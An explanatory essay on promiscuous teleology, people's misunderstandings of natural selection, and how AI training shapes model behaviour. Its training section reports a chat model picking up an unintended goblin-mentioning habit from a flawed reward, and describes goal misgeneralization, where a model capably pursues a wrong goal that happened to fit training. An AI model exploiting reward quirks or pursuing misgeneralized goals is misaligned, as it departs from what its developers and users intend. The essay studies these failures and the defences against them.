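# Promiscuous teleology, misunderstandings of natural selection, and how people see AI training

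## Purpose explanations, natural selection and machine training

A teleological explanation explains why something exists or happens by what it is for. For example, a cup has a handle so that someone can hold it, and an eye is for seeing. People start using such explanations early in life and apply them widely. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that young children would accept that a rock is pointed so that animals will not sit on it. She called the tendency to find purposes in all kinds of things, including rocks and clouds, promiscuous teleology.

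Natural selection and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models both produce results that look purposeful, though no maker puts each one in place. Selection has given animals eyes, kidneys and camouflage. Training shapes what a model does, and possibly what it pursues, through a very large number of small numerical changes that nobody writes by hand. People are quick to find purposes, but this does not seem to make natural selection easy for them to understand. The review *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009) reports that it is not unusual for surveys to find that fewer than one person in ten has a working understanding of it.

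People who see a purpose in a pointed rock may miss a process that really does shape goals, perhaps partly because a purpose can seem like a complete explanation. Once they have said what an organ does, they may feel no need to ask how it came to be there. If they do ask, they already have a familiar answer, which is that someone wanted it there.

### Purposes that someone intended and purposes that nobody did

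The cup handle has a design-based purpose, which is a purpose a thing has because its maker intended it. Kostas Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, states that an artefact has a certain function only if some agent meant it to do that job. A handle also lets a cup hang from a hook, but that is only a possible use, not a function, unless the potter intended it.

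An eye has a purpose even though nobody designed it. Its purpose is selection-based, meaning that the trait has the purpose because its past effects caused it to survive or be copied, whether or not anyone intended this. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024) outlines how early eye-like structures let some organisms see, how those organisms survived and reproduced more successfully than others, and how the genes for eyes spread. It contrasts the eye with a river that supposedly flows downstream "to get to the ocean". Nobody designed the river to reach the ocean, and rivers were not selected for reaching it, so the purpose is added by the person describing the river.

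An old objection to saying that eyes exist for seeing is that seeing comes after the eye and so cannot have produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists this apparent backwards causation among the standard objections to purpose-talk in biology. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright offered an analysis that helps to remove the problem. On his account, "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. Under natural selection, this explanation works across generations. Descendants have eyes because of what their ancestors' eyes did, not because of any future event.

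In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) defends a broad version of this account, in which a trait's function is an activity that led to the trait being copied or retained more than its rivals. He argues that defining functions by their history also separates them from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing explains why noses exist. The definition also explains how a trait can malfunction. A blind eye is still for seeing, because its blindness doesn't change what eyes did for the animal's ancestors.

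Robert Cummins, whose objection Kampourakis reports, argued against this account that competing versions of a trait usually have the same function, so the function cannot explain why one version spread and another disappeared. For example, good eyes and poor eyes are both for seeing. This objection weakens the claim that eyes evolved because of their function. It does less to weaken the claim that animals whose eyes saw better left more descendants, and selection-based purpose needs only the second claim.

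A need-based explanation claims that a trait arose because its bearer needed or wanted it, and gives no mechanism. The standard example in psychology, from Kelemen (2012), in *Teleological minds*, is that giraffes got long necks because they needed them to reach high food. The need does come before the long neck, as a cause should, but the explanation doesn't say how a need could lengthen anything. Some people add that giraffes stretch towards the leaves and pass on the result, or that a personified Nature notices the problem and supplies the neck. Kelemen suspects that students who give only the basic explanation often have a fuller story like these in mind, and that researchers underestimate how many do. Kampourakis goes further and classes appeals to need as a concealed form of design, in which the organism's own needs replace a designer's intention.

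Wording alone rarely shows which explanation a speaker has in mind. Kampourakis imagines green and brown beetles in a brown habitat, where only brown ones remain after some generations. "They are brown in order to hide from birds" could mean that God or Nature recoloured them, that the beetles turned brown because they needed to, or that birds ate the green ones. The last reading is sound biology. He therefore advises teachers to find out how the student thinks the trait arose, rather than object to the phrase "in order to".

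### Natural selection in a thousand moths

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* quotes Darwin's description of it as the "principle, by which each slight variation, if useful, is preserved". Selection pressure comes from overproduction. An oyster may release 114 million eggs in one spawning, but in a stable population an average of only two offspring per pair of parents grow up to breed. When so few survive, a small difference in the chance of surviving can matter a great deal.

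In a hypothetical population of 1,000 moths, 100 are dark and 900 are light. If 55% of the dark moths and 50% of the light ones survive to breed, 55 dark moths and 450 light ones remain, and the dark share rises from 10% to 55/505, or 10.9%. The share rises without any moth changing colour or anything in the process aiming at darkness.

If young moths also take their parents' colour and every survivor leaves the same number of young, the next generation starts at 10.9% dark. The ratio of dark to light moths grows by a factor of 55/50, or 1.1, each generation. It began at 1 to 9, so after n generations it is 1.1ⁿ/9. Dark moths become the majority in the 24th generation and pass 90% in the 47th, even though a naturalist watching for a single season could easily overlook their survival advantage.

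Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal survival. If the whole population were light, unequal survival could not change the mix of colours. If colour did not pass from parent to young, the gain to 10.9% would not carry over to the next generation. If both colours survived equally well, their shares would change only by chance.

The example also shows how people misunderstand natural selection. Biology educators distinguish the correct, variational view from a mistaken, transformational one. On the variational view, a population changes because some of its differing members leave more offspring than others. *Understanding Natural Selection* puts it this way: "Organisms do not evolve; populations evolve." On the transformational view, a species changes because all its members change together. Someone told only that "the moths are getting darker" could picture either a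 growing proportion of dark moths or each moth turning a shade greyer.

The first dark moth came from a mutation, an error in copying genetic material. Such errors do not become more likely because they would be useful. Adaptation therefore takes two steps. New variants arise regardless of their effects, and then those that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common. Calling the whole process chance ignores the second step, while saying that moths darken because they need to treats the two steps as one. An advantage that a variant will have in a century cannot help it spread now, and if the surroundings changed so that light moths survived better, light moths would become more common again.

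Selection is an emergent process, meaning that its overall pattern comes from many local interactions with nothing directing the whole. In the moth example, each moth lives or dies where it happens to be, and together these deaths produce the rising curve. Selection can also act as an optimization process, which repeatedly moves something toward higher or lower values of some measure. Here the measure is the population's average survival rate, which rises from 50.5% to about 50.54% in one generation. Nothing has to intend this movement for it to count as optimization, though the word may suggest someone who wants the best result.

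### How training changes a model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such models learn to do tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. When a model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Training also produces the intermediate steps of the calculation. In an image-recognition model, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either.

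The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent, which changes each of a model's numbers slightly in the direction that reduces its error. One number is enough to see it work. Call the number w and let the error be (w − 3)². Start at w = 0, where the error is 9. The slope of the error at any point is 2(w − 3), which here is −6; a negative slope means that the error falls as w grows. The rule is to subtract the slope times a small step size, say 0.1:

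new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

The error is now 5.76. At w = 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the next two updates give w = 1.08 and w = 1.464. Each step moves w a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. After ten steps w is about 2.68, and after twenty about 2.97.

The update uses only the slope at the current point, without first finding where the error is lowest and planning a route there. In this toy example, the reader can see the 3 in the formula. A real model has billions of numbers instead of one, its error comes from comparing outputs with a mass of examples, and nobody knows beforehand what values the numbers will end up with. The example also differs from the moth case because the single number itself changes, while no individual moth did.

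Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it scores higher on a reward signal. Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways, A or B, equally often, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. Let a number θ set the probability of A as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starting from θ = 0. The average reward is then the probability of A, and its slope at θ = 0 is 0.25. One step uphill, with a step size of 1, moves θ to 0.25 and raises the probability of A from 50% to about 56%. Engineers call this slope the policy gradient, where the policy is the model's rule for choosing outputs. In practice they have to estimate it from a sample of answers, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that one large step on a noisy estimate can ruin the model. The reward is a number in this calculation, and the method does not require the model to want it or to contain any record of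 it.

Developers still need a way to score the model's answers. For mathematics or computer code, a program can often check the answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward for the first model. Human judgement therefore affects the first model indirectly, through predictions of what people would prefer.

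### What the makers want, what the training measures and what the model learns

In discussions of AI, the word "goal" can refer to several things, which can differ from one another. The designer's goal is what the people who train a model want it to do. The training objective is the measured quantity, such as loss (a measure of error) or reward, that training adjusts the model to improve. The learned goal is the aim, if any, towards which the trained model's behaviour is directed.

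OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for a time had an optional "Nerdy" personality. Its designers wanted a playful, enthusiastic style, and the training objective included a reward meant to encourage it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this reward also tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing those words scored better than answers to the same problems without them. The model learned to bring up goblins. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

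Developers had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but the habit spread, and mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that setting. OpenAI attributes part of this to a feedback loop, in which answers containing the habit entered later training data and made it more common still. A fondness for goblins is barely a goal, and "habit" may be the better word, which is why the definition of a learned goal includes "if any". Even so, the designers' aim, the training objective and the learned behaviour were clearly different. The designers wanted playfulness, the objective scored something that overlapped with playfulness, and the model learned a behaviour that spread beyond the setting the designers had in mind.

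In that case the reward was faulty, but a model can also go wrong when the reward is exactly right. For example, a cleaning robot might be rewarded for putting rubbish in the bin, but trained in rooms where the bin is nearly always by the window. "Take rubbish to the bin" and "take rubbish to the window" earn almost the same reward in those rooms, so we can tell which one the robot learned only by putting it in an unfamiliar room where the bin is somewhere else. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The model behaves capably, but as if it were pursuing a different goal that happened to fit the training situations.

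*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can still occur when training comes close to maximising average reward. If the bin stands elsewhere in one training room in a thousand, a robot that always heads for the window loses at most a thousandth of the average reward it could earn, and training that stops slightly short of the maximum may never correct it. The paper's alternative objective is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a model earns and the most it could have earned. This gives the odd room much more weight. The paper proves that the failure cannot occur under this objective, even when it is only approximately optimised. In simple simulated worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

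Things a model learns may have purposes of their own, as an eye does. Garson holds that trial-and-error learning can create functions within one animal's lifetime. If an animal runs, jumps and pulls a lever, and only the lever brings food, it pulls the lever more often, and getting food becomes the function of that behaviour. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to the weights of language models, on the ground that a configuration's function is determined by how it helps reduce loss during training. This is a bolder step, because Garson requires a population of differing items, some of which do better than others. The items need not be copied, since he grants functions to brain connections that merely last longer than others. Competing answers to one question meet the population requirement fairly well, but the single w in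 the gradient descent example had no rivals.

Unlike natural selection, which produced dark moths without anyone wanting them, training is run by people who want something from it. Developers choose the data and the reward, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between further training and tests until the results meet their specifications. This makes them more like pigeon breeders than like anything in the wild. A chatbot therefore has a design-based purpose, as a cup does, and it is correct to say that it exists to answer questions. But a developer's wishes do not directly determine a model's weights, just as a breeder's wishes do not directly determine a pigeon's genes. OpenAI's wish for playful prose explains why there was a reward for it, but the goblins came from what the reward happened to score.

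## Experiments on who sees purpose in nature

Adults with some science education generally think that eyes are for seeing but that mountains aren't for anything. Psychologists disagree about whether children start out with that distinction or learn it. Frank Keil argued that they start out with it. In his view, called selective teleology, young children see purposes in artefacts and in the parts of plants and animals but not in rocks or clouds, because a sense of biological function is part of how they think about living things from the beginning. In Kelemen's rival view, promiscuous teleology, children see purposes almost everywhere until they learn how natural things form.

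In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) traces the habit of seeing purpose in nature to an early interest in what people are trying to do. By about twelve months, infants expect people to pursue goals, and they notice when people use objects to do so. Most objects around a baby, such as spoons and nappies, are there because somebody wants to use them. A child who later doesn't know why a rock is pointy may use the same kind of explanation, even without thinking that people made the rock. Preschoolers know that people make chairs but not mountains, though many say that God made the mountains.

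### Emeralds, plants and pointy rocks

Keil's evidence included a 1992 experiment with kindergartners and second graders. He showed each child either a plant or an emerald and asked which of two reasons better explained why it was green. One was that tiny parts mix to give a green colour. The other was that being green "helps there be more of them". Second graders preferred the purpose for plants and the physical reason for emeralds. The kindergartners leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

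Kelemen objected that the word "helps" alone could produce this result. People talk about helping living things, so the word sounds natural for a plant but wrong for an emerald. A child could reject an explanation with "helps" for the emerald and still think that emeralds are green for a purpose. Her own experiments used the phrase "so that", which sounds as natural for a stone as for an animal.

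She had already asked preschoolers what various things were "for", and told them they could say a thing wasn't for anything. They said that mountain peaks were "to climb" and that lions were "for walking". In a follow-up, she asked whether a tiger was made for activities like these or could just do them. Children tended to say that things of every kind were made for something, while adults were much more selective. But asking what something is for suggests that it has a purpose, and children might not understand "for" as adults do. So in the 1999 experiments she gave older children a choice between two explanations.

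The participants in Study 1 were 16 undergraduates and 48 children from an American inner-city school. The children were split evenly between first, second and fourth grade, with average ages of about seven, eight and ten. All participants saw pictures of unfamiliar prehistoric animals and of nonliving things found where the animals lived: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. For each animal, the experimenter asked about a part of its body, something it did, and the nonliving thing nearby. For each question, participants chose between a physical explanation and a purpose, picking the one that made most sense to them.

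For the rock, the physical answer was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. Half the participants chose between this and a purpose that benefited the rock, "so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them". The other half chose between the physical answer and a purpose that benefited animals instead, which was that they could scratch themselves on the points when they itched. The table gives the percentage of choices for the purpose. Random choosing would give 50%.

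| Group | Body part, benefit to the animal | Body part, benefit to others | Nonliving thing, benefit to itself | Nonliving thing, benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grade | 53 | 53 | 78 | 63 |
| Second grade | 72 | 59 | 72 | 78 |
| Fourth grade | 66 | 53 | 44 | 69 |
| Adults | 81 | 25 | 13 | 9 |

With the two kinds of benefit combined, first graders chose a purpose for nonliving things 71% of the time, second graders 75%, fourth graders 57% and adults 11%. Eleven of the 16 adults never chose a purpose for a nonliving thing, while 15 of the 16 second graders did so at least twice in four questions. These results contradict selective teleology's prediction that children would answer like adults here.

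Adults thought an animal might have a long neck so that it could grab fish, but not so that it could hold up tired friends. The children were more willing to accept purposes that helped others, although by second grade they too preferred purposes that served the animal itself.

Each figure in the table is based on only 32 choices, so small differences mean little. First graders chose purposes for body parts no more often than chance, which neither theory predicts. Kelemen treated this as a fluke, and in her next study first graders chose them about three-quarters of the time. The physical answers were also weak explanations. Saying that bits of stuff piled up does little to explain why the result was pointy, and some children may have picked the purpose because it at least had something to do with pointiness.

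Children might also have taken the task for a game of make-believe. To rule this out, Study 2 began by giving a new group of the same size a short science lesson, with pictures, on how the sun warms water and the vapour rises and cools into droplets that form a cloud. The experimenter then asked the children to "think like a scientist". The rates for nonliving things were 68% in first grade, 72% in second, 44% in fourth and again 11% among adults.

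Only the fourth graders seem to have shifted, from 57% to 44%, which took them down to chance. But when Kelemen analysed the two studies together, she found no significant effect of the lesson on any group. The drop may just reflect a different set of 16 children. The evidence for an age difference is much stronger. Across both studies, fourth graders chose purposes for nonliving things half the time, compared with about 70% of the time for younger children.

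A more explicit lesson worked no better. In *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, Kelemen (2003) told some seven- and eight-year-olds in Boston that a scientist would reject the idea that clouds are fluffy so that they can float. These children chose purpose-based explanations 77% of the time, compared with 63% for classmates who heard the original lesson. With 23 children in all, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it gives no sign that the correction helped.

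In the original script, the experimenter introduced each rock or pond as part of the animal's surroundings, which could have hinted that the animal's needs explained the rock or pond. Kelemen removed these possible hints for the same Boston group, and the children still chose purposes for nonliving things more than 70% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that American schoolchildren like purpose explanations for rocks. They are weaker evidence of what the children believe. Kelemen left two possibilities open. Children may think of a purpose only when asked for an explanation they don't have, and not see rocks that way from day to day. Or they may believe the natural world is designed, so that a river too dirty to drink from is broken in the way a refrigerator can be. Having children choose between two ready-made answers cannot settle which is right, but the second possibility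 gets some support from work in which children from both religious and non-religious homes said that God made natural objects.

### Children in London and adults without schooling

The United States is unusually religious for a rich country, and people who believe in a divine designer believe that things were made for a purpose. American children might therefore have picked up their answers from the talk around them. Kelemen tested this in Britain, where fewer people said they knew without doubt that God exists (21%, compared with 63% of Americans, in the surveys she cites). She repeated Study 2, including the cloud lesson, with 48 children at two state schools in West London.

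British children chose purposes for nonliving things 59% of the time, against 61% for American children. But British seven- and eight-year-olds were less willing than their American peers to say that an animal has a certain body part for the benefit of others. Among eight-year-olds, 33% of British choices and 61% of American ones were purposes of that kind. The evidence that British children preferred purposes for nonliving things was also slightly weaker, because the preference was significantly above chance in the whole sample but only near the threshold for significance in the younger groups taken separately.

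Adults in the two countries differed more. Kelemen reports that when she asked people to write their own answers to questions such as why thunderstorms occur, American adults gave purposes for nonliving things 23% of the time and British adults 12%. For animals the figures were 53% and 27%, and people who rated themselves as more religious gave more purposes. So religion may affect how much adults keep the habit, even if it has little effect on whether young children have it. But the contrast in religious exposure is mild, because Britain has a long Christian history and a London child with no religion at home still grows up with carols and school assemblies.

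Schooling seems to matter a good deal. Casler and Kelemen (2008) gave a similar choice of explanations to two groups of Roma adults from one community in Romania, one with little or no science training and one with formal schooling. The first group was more likely to accept purposes for nonliving natural things than either the schooled group or American adults. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people outgrow promiscuous teleology just by getting older. However, the adults were not randomly assigned to schooling, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their answers.

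### Judging explanations in a hurry

Education might remove the childhood habit or only teach people to overrule it. If overruling it takes effort, hurried adults should answer more like children. Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset tested this in 2009 by asking undergraduates to judge whether statements were good explanations, either at a fast pace, at a moderate pace or with no time limit. The hurried students accepted more scientifically unwarranted explanations that appealed to purpose, but they made no more mistakes than the others on the control statements.

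A stricter test is to rush people whose job is to find physical explanations for nature. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, recruited 80 chemists, geologists and physicists. Their universities included Harvard, MIT and Yale, according to Newswise's *Even Professional Scientists Are Compelled to See Purpose in Nature*. The scientists marked 100 sentences as true or false. Thirty test sentences gave a false purpose for something in nature, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The other 70 were controls. Some gave physical causes, either true (soda fizzes because it releases carbon dioxide) or false (oceans have waves because they contain a lot of salt water). Others gave purposes for things people do, either true (putting on perfume to smell pleasant) or false (chewing food to strengthen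 the jaw).

If time pressure merely made people careless or inclined them to press "true", they should also make more errors on the false control sentences. When rushed, the scientists accepted more false purposes without a matching rise in errors on the controls. With unlimited time, they still accepted some false purposes, about 15% by one later count.

The researchers ran the same test on professors of English and history, who also accepted more purpose-based explanations when hurried. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the professors accepted fewer than college students did and no more than the scientists. Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that long education of any kind partly masks the tendency, and that specialist science training adds nothing further. That may be right, but people who become professors probably differed from the average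 student before their education began. They may simply read odd sentences more warily.

#### The same task in Beijing

In *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues gave the task to 105 students in Beijing, China, where schools and universities have long taught an anti-religious outlook. The students had either unlimited time or 5.3 seconds per sentence, which was just enough to read it and answer, judging by a pilot group's reading speeds. Time pressure raised errors by 14 percentage points on the test sentences and 6 points on the controls. Few of the students believed in gods, and those who did accepted no more false purposes than the rest.

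Culture did seem to affect how many test sentences students accepted overall. Western students in earlier studies had accepted more than half on average, and the Chinese students accepted markedly fewer. The gap between the Chinese students and the American undergraduates from the 2013 study was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Students in both places accepted more purposes when hurried, but they started from different levels. Translation could account for part of the gap. The researchers dropped several sentences because bilingual reviewers found the Mandarin ambiguous, although the pattern was the same with those sentences left in.

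Some research in other societies is consistent with this. Rottman and colleagues cite a study that found more purpose explanation among Quechua speakers in Peru than in the United States, and another that found secular Jewish children in Israel attributed purposes to kinds of animals and people much less than orthodox children did. They also report that they tried to reproduce the time-pressure effect in unpublished work and failed.

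#### Hurry, and blame for accidents

Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, mainly studied whether people who see purposes in nature also read intentions into accidents, but they also found the time-pressure effect again. They had 157 American students either answer within 2 seconds or wait 10 seconds before answering. Of nine sentences stating false purposes, the hurried students accepted 5.86 on average and the delayed students 4.52, a difference of about 15 percentage points, close to the one in Beijing. Because one group had to rush and the other had to wait, this difference combines the effects of hurry and enforced reflection. The analysis also covers only these nine sentences, so unlike the earlier studies, it cannot show that errors on other sentences rose less.

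The students also judged stories in which the outcome did not match the character's intention. In one, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, and the friend dies of poisoning. Someone who assumes that outcomes are intended should blame her more. But students who accepted more false purposes were no more likely to judge by outcomes. In a second study, of 134 adults, those who favoured purpose-based explanations more were somewhat more likely to call the accidental harm unacceptable (a correlation of about 0.25 in size). They did not differ from the others on whether she should be punished or on stories about failed attempts to harm. Most participants correctly identified what the characters had meant to do.

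### A hidden belief or a weaker check

Kelemen and her colleagues interpret the time-pressure results as evidence that people see nature as purposeful by default throughout their lives, and that educated adults suppress the thought when they have time. A more modest interpretation, which doesn't require anyone to hold a belief about purposes in nature, is that false purposes sound plausible and hurried people don't take the time to spot what is wrong with them.

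The control sentences are evidence against general carelessness, but they do not separate these two readings because they sound less plausible than the test sentences. "Oceans have waves because they contain a lot of saltwater" is fairly easy to reject. "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light" is harder because the ozone layer does protect the Earth, so the student has to notice that only the "in order to" is wrong.

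The size of the difference in Beijing also depends on how one measures it, because the students made many more errors on the test sentences than on the controls even without a time limit. If, with invented starting points, errors rose from 30% to 44% on test sentences and from 5% to 11% on controls, the increase in percentage points would be larger for the test sentences. But the odds of an error would have grown more on the controls, by a factor of 2.3 compared with 1.8 on the test sentences. This is less of a concern for the 2009 undergraduates, whose errors on the controls did not rise.

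If people must make an effort to suppress a default belief in purpose, those who are worse at suppressing automatic responses should accept more false claims about purpose. Rottman and colleagues tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word while ignoring the word. They found no relation between performance on the task and acceptance of false claims. Students who knew more biology and earth science accepted fewer of these claims, but this fits either explanation, since knowledge could help a person suppress a belief or spot a mistake.

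*Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* reports five experiments with 843 people that support something closer to the modest reading. It proposes that people judge a purpose by how well a thing's form suits the job, such as how well a long tail suits balancing. People found false purposes more acceptable when the fit was good, both with and without time pressure. Fit is a quick cue that usually works, because a good match between form and job is rarely an accident in living things and artefacts. A person could rely on it without any view about who or what arranged the match.

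Alzheimer's disease damages the detailed knowledge that people use to explain things, and patients accept more unwarranted purpose explanations than healthy people of the same age. However, they are no more likely to invoke an intentional creator. Together with the weak link to moral judgement, this makes it doubtful that a hidden belief in design underlies every purpose explanation. The evidence for a lasting tendency to explain things by purpose is much stronger than the evidence for any particular belief behind it.

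### Rain from the plant's point of view

A child who says that rain is for plants might mean that someone made rain for the plants' sake, or that plants need rain. *Teleological reasoning about nature*, by ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, argues that psychologists have too often assumed the first meaning. The paper calls its alternative interpretation relational-deictic. "Relational" means that the purpose belongs to a relation between two things, such as rain and a plant, and "deictic" means that it depends on point of view. Trees are for nesting from a bird's point of view and for shade from a hiker's.

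Two puzzles led them to this view. Infants distinguish animals from artefacts very early, so it would be strange if schoolchildren treated tigers as a sort of artefact. And Indigenous peoples with great practical knowledge of nature often talk in ways that psychologists would score as mistaken. For example, Menominee children and adults in Wisconsin will say, correctly, that porcupines may kill trees by stripping the bark but help the forest by letting in light.

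Their main example is a pine wood in California where jays live. The jays eat insects that damage the trees and spread the trees' seeds, and the pines do badly where the birds have left. Being a home for birds is therefore part of why the pines are there, although a Western-trained scientist would probably deny it because pines grow from seeds. Some purposes in these experiments have no such effect. An animal's thirst doesn't bring rainclouds, even if the rain is useful to the animal.

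If the relational account is right, people should readily give one thing several purposes, the purposes should change with the point of view, and nobody should need to assume a designer. ojalehto and colleagues explain the scientists' errors in the same way. A geologist who agrees that the ozone layer is there to protect the Earth may be describing a relation rather than reverting to a childhood way of thinking. Similar phrases also appear in scientific papers.

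Rottman and colleagues replied to the relational account with their Chinese results. Other research has found that Chinese adults pay more attention to relations than Americans do, and will group a monkey with a banana where Americans group it with a panda. If purpose explanations came from relational thinking, Chinese students should accept more of them, but they accepted fewer. This is weak evidence against the relational account, because the two countries also differ in religion, schooling and language, and nobody measured how relationally the individual students thought.

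A better comparison is between the test sentences themselves. In some, a second party benefits, as when earthworms tunnel "in order to aerate the soil". In others, it is hard to find any point of view, as in "Mountains fold inwards in order to maintain mass" or "Molecules fuse in order to create matter". The relational account explains why someone would accept the sentence about earthworms, but it does little to explain why they would accept the one about mountains. It has similar trouble with Kelemen's first graders, who liked the idea that rocks are pointy to save themselves from being smashed, because it would require the children to take the rock's point of view. Some communities do encourage people to take the perspective of nonhuman things, but these children were at school in an American city.

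The preschoolers who said tigers were made for something, and not just able to do it, also sound more like believers in design. But the relational account does give a reason to score answers cautiously, because someone who marks "birds transfer seeds in order to help plants germinate" as true may only mean that birds do help.

### When adults accept a purpose

In all these experiments, people had to guess how the rock or the long neck came about. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) told participants how each thing came about, to find out whether ordinary people follow Larry Wright's rule that a thing's purpose must be part of why it is there.

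Thirty-six Harvard undergraduates read versions of stories about caves, animals and artefacts. In one story, Sally owns a park with caves that tourists like for their echoes. In the design version, she enlarges all the caves to make the echoes louder. In another version, she does not know that tourists like the echoes, but she sees that big caves are popular and enlarges the rest for that reason. In the accident version, she enlarges the caves by mistake while making them safer, and the tourists happen to love the result. The students said whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was a good answer to why the caves are large.

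Participants accepted the purpose in 86% of the design stories, 50% of the stories in which the owner didn't know about the effect, and 17% of the accidents. Their answers depended on how the feature came about, and did not differ significantly between stories about a cave, a cat's ears or a satellite dish. They tended to accept a purpose even for a cave if the echo had helped to make the cave large, and to reject one even for a hat if the feature was an accident. Keil and Kelemen had both described adults as judging purposes by the kind of thing involved. Given these results, adults may use the kind of thing mainly as a clue to its history.

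The middle figure is puzzling because the echo did cause the enlargement even when Sally didn't know about it. Without the echo, the big caves would not have been popular. Perhaps half the students had missed this, so Lombrozo and Carey checked with a story about Fred, who engineers gophers to eat weeds. His customers prefer pointy claws because they damage weed roots, and Fred copies the popular gophers without knowing why they sell. Participants agreed 81% of the time that Fred would not have made pointy claws standard if they hadn't damaged roots, but they accepted only 53% of the time that the gophers have pointy claws because the claws damage roots. About 70% of those who rejected this explanation still agreed that the effect had made the difference, so misunderstanding the story cannot account for most of the rejections.

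The next experiment tested whether people accept purpose-based explanations only when someone intended the result. In it, 36 students read that a lemur had large eyes either because anthropologists had bred the animals that were best at catching bugs, or because such lemurs had lived longer and left more young. They accepted "because large eyes are better for catching bugs" 78% of the time for breeding and 94% of the time for natural selection, whose results nobody intends. The difference was not significant, and the results don't suggest that people need a designer to accept such an explanation.

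Lombrozo and Carey concluded that an effect counts as a thing's purpose only if it helped bring the thing about through a process that fits a general pattern. Breeding, design and natural selection are familiar patterns. A shopkeeper copying a popular feature without understanding it is an unfamiliar one, at least until people have seen a few examples. To test this, they gave one group two similar stories about Fred before the one about claws. Acceptance of the purpose explanation was 58% among people who read only the last story and 81% among those who had read the others first. Repeating the accident stories had no such effect, which rules out the explanation that people were just getting used to hearing about functions.

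They propose that people want explanations they can use again. Someone explaining a forest fire mentions the campfire and leaves out the oxygen, though both were necessary, because oxygen is present every day, whether or not there is a fire. An effect that regularly shapes what gets made or kept is similarly useful to know about. If the echo mattered only through an odd chain of events in one park, knowing about it would be little help in understanding another park.

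These results suggest that a seven-year-old who accepts that rocks are pointy for scratching may be using the same two conditions as an adult, while believing that some agent or process shapes rocks to be useful. That child would need better information about rocks. Lombrozo and Carey also allow that young children may not yet care how a thing came about, and may accept any purpose it happens to serve. In that case, they would need to learn that a useful effect is not enough to explain why something exists.

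The 94% for natural selection does not show that the students understood it well. They were told in the story that lemurs with bigger eyes caught more bugs and left more young, and they only had to judge an answer. None of them accepted that the lemurs had large eyes because they wanted them, but a student who has to explain the eyes without that help may give that explanation.

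## What tests show about students' understanding of natural selection

Unlike the lemur stories, most tests on natural selection require students to explain the mechanism themselves, and their mistakes are fairly regular. The psychologist Andrew Shtulman wanted to know whether these are separate mistakes or parts of one misunderstanding of how species change.

Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, tested 42 students at Harvard's summer school, 29 of them still in high school, and three people with doctorates in biology. The students had taken 1.5 biology classes on average, and about three-quarters said they were familiar with Darwin's theory. The test had 30 questions, five on each of six topics: variation, inheritance, adaptation, domestication, the formation of new species, and extinction. Shtulman told everyone to answer according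 to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it. Answers scored +1 if they fitted the variational view, −1 if they fitted the transformational view, and 0 if they could fit either.

Earlier researchers had often searched students' answers for purpose words. Shtulman thought this was too crude, because Darwin also used purpose words to describe natural selection, so using them doesn't show that someone misunderstands it. Counting errors doesn't help much either, because ten unrelated mistakes and one wrong theory applied ten times give the same total. He therefore checked whether people who made a transformational error on one topic made the same kind of error on the others. Purpose words were still somewhat informative, since the most transformational students used phrases such as "need to" and "in order to" three times as often as the variational ones.

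### Shading moths and breeding corn

One task gave participants 25 outlines of moths in five rows of five. Each row stood for a random sample caught in the English countryside, one every 25 years from 1800 to 1900, while soot from factories was darkening the landscape. Participants shaded each moth in one of five tones from white to dark grey. Someone with a variational view would shade each row as a mixture, with more dark moths in later rows. Someone with a transformational view would make the moths within a row look much alike and each row a little darker than the one before.

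Of the participants, 22% drew a variational pattern, 47% a transformational one and 31% an ambiguous one. These percentages appear to include the three biologists, so the students alone probably did slightly worse. The scoring was also a little harsh, because a pair of rows counted as transformational whenever the later row had a moth darker than any in the earlier row. A student who imagined a new, darker mutant appearing in 1850 would have lost a point for a sound idea.

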